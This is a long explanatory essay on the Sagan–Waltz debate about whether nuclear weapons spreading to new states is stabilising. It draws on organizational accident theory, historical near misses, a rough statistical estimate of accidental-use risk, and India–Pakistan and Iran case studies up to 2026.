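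Routines also reveal hidden weapons. Soviet crews in Cuba in 1962 laid out their air defence missiles in the same star pattern that they used at home, and American analysts recognised it. In the Soviet Union, the military built triple fences around its secret missile silos to protect the warheads from thieves and saboteurs, and gave the access roads distinctively wide curves for the long missiles. Both features helped American photo-interpreters find the silos.

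Sagan gives the example of Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific. Their base at Petropavlovsk used a communications cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. The navy left many messages unencrypted because it thought those waters were safe from American spying, and it put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. In the early 1970s the crew of an American submarine, the USS *Halibut*, found and tapped the cable. The United States could then learn when and where the Soviet submarines would patrol, and keep an attack submarine behind each one.

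The Soviet General Staff went on using the cable until an American spy told Moscow about the operation. This fits Sagan's remaining reason for pessimism, that organizations tend to learn only after a failure. A nuclear force may look safe to its commanders until an enemy attacks it.

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but had no confident second-strike capability until the early 1980s, despite border clashes with the Soviet Union and Soviet nuclear threats in 1969. Sagan acknowledged that technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution had slowed the program. But he also found that the officers in charge of the missiles had argued for more of them without taking the initiative to protect those they had. They developed effective camouflage and cave bases only after 1975, when Mao approved a weapons institute's proposal for better deception. China's submarine-launched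 missiles also lagged because established interests in its army, party and weapons institutes favoured land-based missiles.

### Did deterrence fail?

Deterrence survived all the nuclear cases. In the American cases, civilians refused to start a war or pushed the military services to protect their weapons. Waltz could reasonably say that this is how a state sensitive to consequences behaves. Parts of it make mistakes, and someone with a wider view corrects them because so much is at stake.

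Sagan has a good answer on preventive war. Truman and Eisenhower refused to start one for several reasons, many of which had little to do with Soviet retaliation, such as morality, public opinion, the allies and the misery of governing a ruined country. The United States behaved as Waltz would have predicted, but a leader with fewer scruples, or less interest in what happened after the war, might have decided differently from the same estimate of Soviet forces. The Chinese case in the 1960s supports Waltz better, because fear of Soviet retaliation mattered there.

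Waltz can reply that very few weapons have to survive an attack for deterrence to work. According to Trachtenberg's review in The National Interest, Waltz's chapter in the second edition of his book with Sagan suggests that a state could drive bombs in by truck from a neighbouring country or attack a port from a small boat. Sagan would therefore have to show that a Soviet planner could have been confident of destroying nearly all American bombers, but his evidence shows only that they were badly based. Egypt's defeat doesn't prove his point either, because Israel could survive missing a few conventional aircraft, whereas a few nuclear bombers might have destroyed its cities. Nobody attacked China, although it remained vulnerable for well over a decade, much longer than Waltz's theory would suggest.

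Waltz also had to explain why the superpowers had built far more weapons than he thought deterrence required. He blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" and said that the explanation lay inside the two countries. Sagan replied that if confused thinking in a government could produce too many weapons, confused thinking in an armed service could produce forces that are too easy to destroy. The point is fair, though an oversized arsenal is a much smaller problem for Waltz's theory than a vulnerable one.

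Waltz's general theory of international politics did not require every state to be rational. He argued that states imitate those that do well, and that those that don't "fall by the wayside". Sagan agreed, but pointed out that a nuclear state may fall by the wayside by using its weapons. Competition can weed out badly run firms without much harm to everyone else, but it is a poor safeguard when a single failure could kill millions of people.

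### Karl's test

The political scientist David Karl tested the competing theories on newer nuclear states in his dissertation, *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?* (1996), which examined the Soviet Union's rivalry with China and India's with Pakistan. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) describes how he developed the argument in a later article. The Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 should have been an easy case for the pessimists, since two hostile nuclear states were already shooting at each other. South Asia seemed one of the least likely places for nuclear weapons to keep the peace. Neither rivalry had produced a full-scale war since both sides acquired nuclear capabilities, so Karl judged that pessimism had failed under conditions that favoured it.

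Karl also disputed the pessimists' expectation that new nuclear states would follow the superpowers towards larger arsenals, assembled weapons ready for quick use and authority for lower commanders to fire them. Karl (2001) wrote in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia* that India and Pakistan had so far kept small stocks, probably in component form, with warheads stored separately from the missiles. The US Defense Department thought India could assemble and deploy a few weapons within a few days to a week.

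Karl argued that poverty and caution had helped deterrence. A small arsenal might invite attack, but the rival's arsenal was also small, and neither country could count on its weapons being accurate enough to destroy hidden ones. India's leaders tended to regard nuclear weapons as symbols of national power, and Prime Minister Vajpayee decided on the 1998 tests without consulting the military establishment, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which officers drive nuclear policy. Karl conceded that the tests and both governments' declared intention to build usable weapons partly supported the pessimists' view.

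Sagan's claim is hard to refute with so few cases. Knopf points out that Sagan predicted deterrence would fail at some point, not in every crisis or between every pair of nuclear states. Peter Feaver, another pessimist, observed that a theory that predicted peace correctly 99.5% of the time would be a triumph for social science and still leave a serious danger. Suppose each crisis between nuclear states carried an independent 0.5% chance of nuclear war. The chance of getting through ten crises safely would be about 95%, but the chance of at least one war in a hundred crises would be about 39%. Even at a 5% risk per crisis, ten crises would pass safely about 60% of the time.

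Karl's evidence therefore counts against the view that new nuclear states will quickly blunder into war, but it can't distinguish a small risk from none. Sagan's theory is hard to confirm for the same reason. Knopf thinks the two sides were wrong to present their theories as rivals. He would use Waltz's to predict what most states do most of the time, and Sagan's to explain the exceptions. This is sensible, though it gives up Sagan's stronger claim that organizational failures will eventually defeat deterrence.

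Sagan held to his position in *Sagan Responds* (2010), arguing that Pakistan's generals had fought at Kargil because they thought the bomb would protect them. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), Narang and Sagan grant that nuclear weapons have made their owners more cautious, but argue that new nuclear states may lack stable relations between civilians and soldiers, competent nuclear organizations and forces that can survive a first strike. They also worry about dictators who answer to nobody and may act out of paranoia or revenge. This concern brings Sagan closer to the psychological critics from whom he had once distinguished himself. Such dictators are more likely to want the bomb, but Narang and Sagan think bad organization may help in this one respect, because weak bureaucracies make the bomb harder to build.

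### Sagan's advice

Sagan wanted the United States to put more effort into persuasion to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought American officials needed to understand who was arguing for and against the bomb in each country, and to convince politicians, officers and the public there that the bomb could make them a target for preventive attack. Telling other countries that their weapons would be bad for America was, in his view, of little use.

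Where a country acquired nuclear weapons anyway, Sagan recommended encouraging civilian control of the armed forces, with checks and balances. He acknowledged that powerful officers seldom give up their influence, and that unpopular civilian governments may not want a competent army that could overthrow them. Outside help with civilian control is therefore likely to work best in the countries that need it least.

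The United States could also share warning systems and advice on protecting nuclear forces. But Sagan expected American officials to worry that this would look like approval, and foreign officers to worry that it would expose their weaknesses. He was more open to sharing equipment that prevented accidents, as long as it did not make the weapons quicker to use or persuade new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

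Sagan's boldest proposal was for the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states. He wanted them to keep very small arsenals, store weapon components away from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, and put civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. Karl had cited much the same arrangements in India and Pakistan as evidence against the pessimists. Karl and Sagan could agree that these arrangements were safer than the Cold War arsenals but disagree about whether states would keep them.

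Separated weapons also carry a risk, however, because a government that fears attack will want to assemble them, and a rival that sees the preparations may strike before they are complete. Sagan's proposal reduces the danger of a hasty launch in ordinary times, but it would still need storage sites that could survive an attack and leaders who could resist rushing to assemble the weapons in a crisis.

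## Can nuclear arsenals be kept free of accidents?

Sagan wanted nuclear states to store their warheads apart from their missiles because he doubted that anyone could run a large, ready arsenal safely for long. His view of the risk of an accident or unauthorized launch came from a debate among scholars of organizations, most of whom were writing about power stations, airports and ships.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

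In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, so they cut back the reactor's cooling water, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that the accident resulted more from the design of the whole plant than from any one part or person.

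Normal accident theory is Perrow's claim that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex, but people can usually fix a problem in one department before it harms another. Reactor operators, or officers watching for a missile attack, may have only minutes to respond to a problem.

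Such systems are also awkward to manage, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling requires central control and set responses. This contradiction is on Sagan's list of reasons to expect accidents, which Borrie (2014) reproduces in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

High reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-managed organizations can run very dangerous technology extremely safely. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, traces the research to the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where she worked with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. The Berkeley group studied American air traffic control, flight operations on the navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear power station.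 La Porte and Paula Consolini, in a 1991 paper summarised in Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, described the puzzle that these organizations failed far less often than organization theory predicted.

High reliability theory relies on three strategies. An organization builds in redundancy, so that a backup takes over when a device or person fails. It learns by trial and error, correcting its procedures after each mishap. It also trains and disciplines its members until they share a culture of reliability. These strategies don't assume that people are perfectly rational. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's description of the theorists' belief that good organization can make up for the weaknesses of individuals.

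Redundancy is powerful if the backups fail independently. Suppose two warning devices each give a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If they are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But if a tenth of each device's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a fault in their common power supply, they will coincide about once in 900 days. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. The second device still helps, but simultaneous false alarms are about eleven times as frequent as its designers would expect if they assumed independence.

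Nuclear forces also have difficulty learning by trial and error. Air traffic controllers handle thousands of real flights a day and soon find out which procedures work. Nuclear crews can rehearse a launch, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, and nobody wants to learn from the first mistake. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue more generally that the lessons of high reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

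### Politics, blame and concealment

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used declassified archives to test which of the two theories better fitted the American nuclear forces. He sided with Perrow, but thought Perrow had paid too little attention to politics. People in an organization want things besides safety, such as higher output, a bigger unit or a promotion, and Sagan argued that these aims undermine all three strategies on which high reliability depends.

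Organizations sometimes add backups after an accident because they need to appear to be doing something, or because a new backup brings some unit more money and independence. The extra equipment then makes the system harder to understand. Organizations also learn less from accidents because blaming an operator clears senior people of responsibility, and firing someone costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about incidents when they can. Strong discipline may make matters worse if it teaches members to protect the organization's reputation and despise critics.

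Borrie gives two examples of the United States putting other aims ahead of safety. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices that scientists at Sandia National Laboratory wanted to put in its warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its ageing Titan missiles in service as bargaining chips for arms talks with the Soviet Union, although their liquid fuel made them especially hazardous. In September 1980 a technician dropped a tool down a Titan silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The tool bounced, pierced the missile and caused a fuel leak. The missile later exploded, but its warhead did not detonate.

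### Four near misses

Three of Sagan's best cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American forces were on high alert.

At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Sagan found that nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. No equipment failed and nobody broke a rule, but two sensible plans, one for testing missiles and one for preparing for war, together created a danger that neither would have created alone. The danger depended on Soviet observers knowing about the warheads, which Sagan presents only as a possibility.

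At the height of the crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When the air force investigated afterwards, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done. The case is a problem for Waltz's argument because the president had strong reasons to want control over those missiles, but the officers wanted to be ready to fire, and whoever altered the evidence wanted to avoid trouble.

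On 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated such an attack, and officers in the control room thought it was real. They discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

They could wait because one missile, however terrible for Tampa, could not have disarmed the United States. In this respect Waltz's argument applies to accidents as well as attacks, because a government that is sure its forces will survive has less need to act on a first report. Waiting is harder when the warning is of a massive attack. Borrie records that NORAD again mistook an exercise tape for a real attack in November 1979, and that a faulty computer chip produced a warning of a massive Soviet attack the following June. The technology had changed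 greatly since 1962, but the same kind of mistake happened again 17 years later, which suggests that trial-and-error learning is unreliable.

The fourth case began with a reasonable precaution. In the late 1950s the United States built a large radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar's signal went dead, commanders would not know whether a cable had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the station, so NORAD placed sensors there to report a nuclear explosion by radio. Strategic Air Command wanted more certainty and a means of warning that it controlled itself, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check whether the station was still there.

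The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons because it belonged to the force that the United States kept in the air ready for war. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command had imagined that it might crash and set one off. If that had happened, the radar might have gone silent, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and the bomber would have stopped answering. These would have looked like three separate confirmations of a Soviet attack, even though a single accident had caused them all.

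In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the crash scattered plutonium over the area and that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the next day. No nuclear explosion occurred. Defenders of high reliability theory can point out that the bombs' safety devices worked and that the government learned from the crash within a day. But Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises. Its commanders had apparently accepted the end of the routine flights but not the reason for it. Sagan also found that American commands returned to accident-prone operations of this kind during the brief nuclear alert of October 1973.

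It is hard to decide between the theories from near misses alone, because in each case something went wrong and something else prevented a disaster. Borrie cites a study by Chatham House, a British research institute, that found many occasions when only one person's judgment, against what the equipment or procedures indicated, prevented nuclear use. A good organization tries to train people to doubt their instruments, so these cases may show that the training worked, and they count against high reliability theory less clearly than they first seem to. Malmstrom and Thule are harder to explain this way, because at Malmstrom discipline failed and someone hid the failure, and at Thule the backup itself created the danger.

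### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons that will always work when they give the order and will never go off otherwise. Measures that help with one goal usually hurt the other, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. Letting local commanders fire makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but easier for a commander to start a war by mistake. Requiring several people to approve a launch reduces that risk but slows down a genuine order.

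One answer is a code lock, called a permissive action link. Narang (2020) explains that the lock is part of the warhead or weapon system, and that arming the weapon requires entering the right code within a limited number of tries. Modern locks are hard but not impossible to bypass, and their designers have always accepted that they delay unauthorized use without ruling it out. A delay may be enough if it gives loyal troops time to recover a stolen weapon. States with less money or technical skill can use cheaper methods, such as requiring two or more people to be present at every step.

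In every system of this kind, the leaders must at some point release the code or lift the other controls, and whoever holds the weapon can then use it. States differ in when they do this. Britain's missile submarines have no code locks, and each new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarines' commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government. This guards against a surprise attack on London, but it relies heavily on the crews' professionalism. A state that keeps control in the capital until late in a crisis faces less danger from its own officers, but more from an enemy who might destroy the capital before its leaders release control.

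A code lock would have addressed only part of what went wrong in Sagan's four cases. It could have stopped the Malmstrom officers from launching on their own, provided they did not also have the codes. It would not have helped with the Tampa alarm or a false alarm from Thule, because those would have misled the people authorized to use the codes. It also would not have stopped Soviet leaders from misreading the Vandenberg launch.

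Slowing everything down helps with false alarms, and a state with well-protected forces can accept the delay, so Waltz's theory and Perrow's both support it. Sagan argued in *On the Brink*, his review of the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, that no nuclear policy required the United States to keep more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. Such postures seem to come more from fears about vulnerable forces and from military habit than from Waltz's argument.

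### Small arsenals and strong incentives

Waltz did not think accidents were a good reason to fear new nuclear states. He expected these states to be careful because a warhead that struck another country by mistake could bring retaliation. He argued that every nuclear state had kept control of its weapons through an early period when its forces were crude, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and China had done so even when their relations were at their worst. He also thought a country without the technical skill to look after nuclear weapons would be unable to build them, and a country that bought them would have to hire technicians.

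Waltz also thought that Americans exaggerated the difficulty of preventing accidents because they had large arsenals in mind. Jordan Seng developed this point in a 1997 article, "Less Is More", arguing that a state with a handful of weapons can manage them with a small, simple organization that its leaders supervise directly. It can protect the weapons by hiding them, so it need not keep them ready for instant launch or give distant commanders authority to fire. In Perrow's terms, such an arsenal is less complex and less tightly coupled than the American one was.

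Seng's argument shows that some of Sagan's evidence does not apply to small arsenals. The dangers at Vandenberg and Thule arose from the variety of the American forces, which kept missiles on test beside missiles on alert and used one backup to monitor another. A country with ten warheads in a cave would be unlikely to repeat them. But it could still repeat the Malmstrom incident, which would take only one crew that wanted to be able to fire faster, or the Tampa incident, which would take only one training tape.

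Sagan gave several reasons to expect new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones, including that their weapons may be less safe. United Nations inspectors found that the Iraqi bomb design of the early 1990s contained so much uranium that the weapon would have been on the verge of going off by itself, and one inspector said that a rifle bullet might set it off. Secrecy makes this worse, because a state that hides its programme cannot fully test its safety devices and has no public debate about them. South African engineers judged that their first device, which was untested, did not meet the safety standards they were then developing.

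A small, simple arsenal may still be tightly coupled if the enemy is next door, because this leaves little time to check warnings. In the early Cold War, the superpowers had many hours to check a warning of approaching bombers. That time fell to about thirty minutes when long-range missiles arrived in the 1960s, and did not fall below ten until the 1970s, when missile submarines patrolled off their coasts. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have had very little time from the start.

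Seng's argument depends on leaders keeping the authority to fire to themselves. Sagan's best evidence against this comes from Iraq, a dictatorship whose ruler had good reason to distrust his officers. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, Saddam Hussein gave commanders of his Special Security Organization advance authority over 25 missiles armed with biological agents and 50 chemical warheads. The commanders were to fire them at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and they could treat a loss of all communication with the capital as evidence. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. Saddam's officers did not mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack, but the incident shows how they might have. A leader with few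 weapons may delegate because he fears losing them all or being killed before he can give the order.

Political turmoil also raises the risk of an accident. Waltz asked whom a faction in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at, but a fight at a storage site could cause an accident even if no one meant to use the weapons. In October 1966, during China's Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across the country. He knew the risk, but wanted a public success that would protect the weapons programme from radicals.

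Sagan nevertheless accepted that most of these problems would lie dormant as long as new nuclear states kept their weapons unassembled, which concedes a good deal to Seng. His disagreement with Seng, like his disagreement with Karl, is largely about whether such arrangements will last, and he called the new nuclear states' good safety record "the lull before the storm".

### What a clean record is worth

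Waltz could point out that no accident had ever led to nuclear war. A rough calculation shows how much comfort to take from this. Count as an event any nuclear attack on another country that results from an accident, an unauthorized act or a false warning. Crashed bombers don't count, and neither does the missile without a nuclear warhead that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. There have been no such events, and the number of years in which there might have been one is about 500:

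| State | Counted from | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 |
| Britain | 1952 | 74 |
| France | 1960 | 66 |
| China | 1964 | 62 |
| Israel | about 1967 | 59 |
| India | 1998 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| South Africa | about 1980 to 1990 | 10 |
| Total | | 505 |

Some of the dates are debatable, but the alternatives make little difference. Starting India's count from its first nuclear test, in 1974, would add 24 years, and including the former Soviet republics that briefly had weapons on their soil would add a few more.

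Suppose every arsenal has the same chance p of an accidental attack each year, independently of other arsenals and years. The chance of 500 arsenal-years without an accidental attack is then (1 − p)^500. If p were 1%, that chance would be less than 1%, and we would expect about five accidental attacks by now. The absence of any such attack is therefore strong evidence against a risk that high.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^500 equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/500, or 0.6% per arsenal per year. If that were the true rate, the chance of at least one accidental attack from today's nine arsenals would be 1 − 0.994^9, or about 5%, in a single year and about 42% over the next ten years.

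The bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and the true risk may be far lower. At a risk of 0.1% per arsenal per year, the chance of a clean record so far would be about 61%. At 0.001%, it would be over 99%. A record of no accidents is therefore only weak evidence for one of these risks over the other. Yet with nine arsenals, the higher risk gives a 50% chance of an accidental attack within about 77 years, while the lower one takes about 7,700 years to reach the same chance. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01% just by waiting would take a total of 30,000 arsenal-years without an accident, which with nine arsenals means waiting over 3,000 more years.

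Assuming independence probably makes the record look more informative than it is. Danger is likely to be concentrated in crises, when forces are on alert and a false warning is easier to believe. Three of Sagan's four cases come from the same two weeks. If nearly all the danger fell in ten grave crises, the world would have had ten trials instead of 500, and the upper bound would be about 26% per crisis. Arsenals aren't independent of one another either, because one country's alert tends to provoke another's.

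Treating all arsenals as equally risky is also a problem, because the five oldest nuclear states account for 360 of the 505 years. North Korea could have an annual risk as high as 14% under the same test if judged only on its own 20 years. The record is therefore shortest for the new nuclear states, which were the ones Waltz and Sagan disagreed about.

The risk may also change over time. Borrie cites the writer Nassim Taleb's story of a turkey that grows more confident with every feeding until the day before Thanksgiving. If an accidental attack had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it, so anyone able to look back is more likely than not to find no accidental attacks.

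Near misses provide some of the information missing from a count of zero. The annual risk equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that one of them ends in an attack. Borrie reproduces the Chatham House list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. None ended in an attack, so the same method gives an upper bound of about 21% on the chance that any one incident would. This figure is very rough because the list mixes technical faults with political crises. The list is also surely incomplete, since most nuclear states publish little about their accidents.

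The details of near misses are more useful than their number, since they show how many safeguards were left. In 1961 a B-52 dropped two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began the process of detonation, and Borrie reports that a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety device had failed. This suggests that the fall defeated several safeguards at once, since all but one would have been very unlikely to fail together if they had been independent and reliable. An optimist can say that designers fit several safeguards so that one will hold, but if one fall could defeat several of them, the bomb was much less safe than their number implied.

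There has been no accidental nuclear attack since 1945, so anyone who expected one every decade or two was wrong. This record also lends some support to Waltz's belief that states take care of their weapons, since careless states would probably have had a disaster by now. But it does not show that the risk is low enough to accept for centuries, and the near misses are a reason to doubt that it is. Sagan concluded that people who expect states to manage nuclear weapons safely forever should have to prove it, and the years since 1945 are too few to do so. Waltz could also fairly ask for proof from anyone who thinks the world would avoid another great war without nuclear weapons.

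## Which side has the record since the 1990s supported?

Waltz and Sagan disagreed mainly about newer nuclear states, but most of the evidence they had in 1994 came from the superpowers and China. Since then, India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and fought each other, and India has fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran to keep it from getting nuclear weapons.

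### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the season. The posts overlooked a road that supplied the Indian army further north. India discovered the soldiers in May 1999 and spent two months retaking the heights. India counted 527 of its soldiers killed, and Pakistan's losses are still disputed.

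A small group of generals around the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, planned the operation. Sethi, a Pakistani newspaper editor, calls two of them, Aziz and Mahmud, the "Kargil boys". It is less clear what the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew. In February 1999, when the operation was already under way, he signed the Lahore Declaration, in which India and Pakistan promised to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Foreign Policy Association's *Pakistan the Kargil debate resurfaces* reports that another general, Shahid Aziz, said Sharif knew something was happening but "was not fully in the picture". Musharraf rejected this and accused Shahid Aziz of character assassination.

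India's government kept the war small by forbidding its air force to cross the Line of Control and not opening a second front. On 4 July Sharif flew to Washington to see President Clinton and agreed to pull back. According to Daily Times' *Kargil revisited*, he ordered the withdrawal under American pressure. The army overthrew him in October. Bruce Riedel, an adviser at the Washington meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback when Clinton asked him about it. Musharraf denied any such preparations.

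The start of the war closely fits Sagan's theory. Officers planned a clever local operation, gave little thought to how India would respond, and may not have fully informed their own prime minister. Sethi, like Sagan, thinks the bomb emboldened them.

Waltz replied in the second edition of his book with Sagan that nuclear weapons limit violence even in conflicts over disputed land. Ganguly argued in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping Kargil and the 2001–02 crisis from becoming full-scale wars. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also found nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation for why a larger war did not occur. Pessimists answer that non-nuclear factors averted a larger war (Foreign Policy Blogs 2013).

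India's restraint is only moderate evidence for Waltz, because India also wanted foreign governments on its side and by July was winning anyway. The beginning of the war fits his argument less well than its end. He had written that few governments would run large risks for small gains, but Pakistan's generals ran a large risk to gain some mountain tops.

### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed an explanation for this kind of fighting. It is now known as the stability–instability paradox. If both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither will start a nuclear war. Each then has less reason to fear that a border raid or a small conventional war will turn nuclear, so smaller conflicts become safer to start.

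*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) turns this idea into a formal model, in which a state's incentive to use nuclear weapons first depends on the other side's ability to strike back and on what each side expects the other to do. When one side has an incentive to strike first, conventional war becomes much less likely, because both sides fear it could escalate. Waltz wanted new nuclear states to build secure second-strike forces. If Trager is right, such forces make nuclear war less likely but conventional war more likely, which is a problem for Waltz's argument.

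Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, concluded that the paradox does not explain the violence in South Asia. India has the stronger conventional forces, so if everyone were confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, India could answer a Pakistani raid with a large invasion, and Pakistan would have good reason not to attack. Kapur argued that Pakistan could risk provoking India because a large war might turn nuclear. That danger held India back and brought in foreign mediators.

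Snyder and Kapur both expect small wars between nuclear states, but for nearly opposite reasons. Snyder argues that a safer nuclear balance encourages fighting, while Kapur argues that it would remove Pakistan's protection against India. Kargil fits Kapur better, since Pakistan, the weaker state, attacked and India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control.

### A stray missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, it flew 124 kilometres inside the country in three minutes and 44 seconds before hitting a cold-storage building. The missile carried no nuclear warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan did not shoot it down, although the country's military said it had tracked the whole flight.

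India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, an air force inquiry found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal 2022, in the defence publication Janes). One of the three went to court, arguing that the air force had trained him to maintain the missile, not to operate it.

The launch is a very clear example of what Sagan had warned about. A professional force under firm civilian control launched a weapon at a nuclear-armed neighbour although no one in authority had decided to. The government then changed its explanation, and the operators took the blame. If the dismissed officer was right about his training, whoever assigned him to the job was also at fault.

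Waltz's side can point to Pakistan's response. Its officers watched an Indian missile come in and did not fire back, much as NORAD waited out the false report about Tampa in 1962. A single missile could not have disarmed Pakistan or the United States. It also helped that India and Pakistan were not in a crisis. Pakistan would have found it much harder to read the missile as a mistake during a war, and the two countries were at war three years later.

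### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility. On 7 May India began Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as militant camps. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one beside Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. The fighting stopped on 10 May.

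The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* lists cyber attacks and naval manoeuvres alongside the air strikes, and concludes that Indian and Pakistani forces leave little margin for error in a future conflict. Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* notes that the two countries had not fired at military sites in each other's heartland since their 1971 war.

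To support his reading of Kargil, Waltz quoted an Indian admiral, Raja Menon, who thought the war showed that the nuclear threshold probably lay in the two countries' heartlands and not on the ceasefire line. But in 2025 each country struck the other's heartland, and neither used nuclear weapons. Optimists can conclude that deterrence is stronger than Menon supposed, while pessimists can respond that nobody knows where the threshold is and that each crisis tempts both governments to go a little further.

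Both sides nonetheless showed restraint. The fighting lasted four days and neither army invaded. South Asian Voices reports that nuclear signalling was muted, whereas in the 2019 crisis India had reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine to deter Pakistan. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* explains the fighting by the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons prevent major wars but permit minor ones. Snyder's version of the paradox fits 2025 better than Kargil, because in 2025 the stronger state struck deep into the weaker one, apparently confident that the war would stay conventional.

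That confidence depended on Pakistan reading India's missiles correctly. In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that when India fired a BrahMos at the base near Rawalpindi, the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in dramatizing the danger. But no one could reliably make that judgment so quickly, whatever the incentives, and a fault like the one in 2022 could have caused India to launch another missile by accident.

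Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) counts six wars and crises between India and Pakistan since the 1998 tests: Kargil, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. It says nuclear deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war. But by the test applied earlier to accidents, six crises without nuclear use are too few to rule out a risk as high as 39% in each.

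### Iran and preventive war

Sagan's first requirement was that no state attack a rival that is still arming, and Iran has become the main test case. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012), Waltz argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably be the best outcome of the dispute over its programme. He blamed instability in the Middle East largely on Israel's position as the region's only nuclear state. Israel had been able to bomb its rivals' nuclear programmes with few consequences. He expected Israel and Iran to deter each other once both had the bomb, as other pairs of nuclear states had done.

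Waltz also considered what would happen if Iran stopped just short of a bomb, keeping the ability to build one quickly. He thought the United States might accept this but Israel might not. This turned out to be the important case. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

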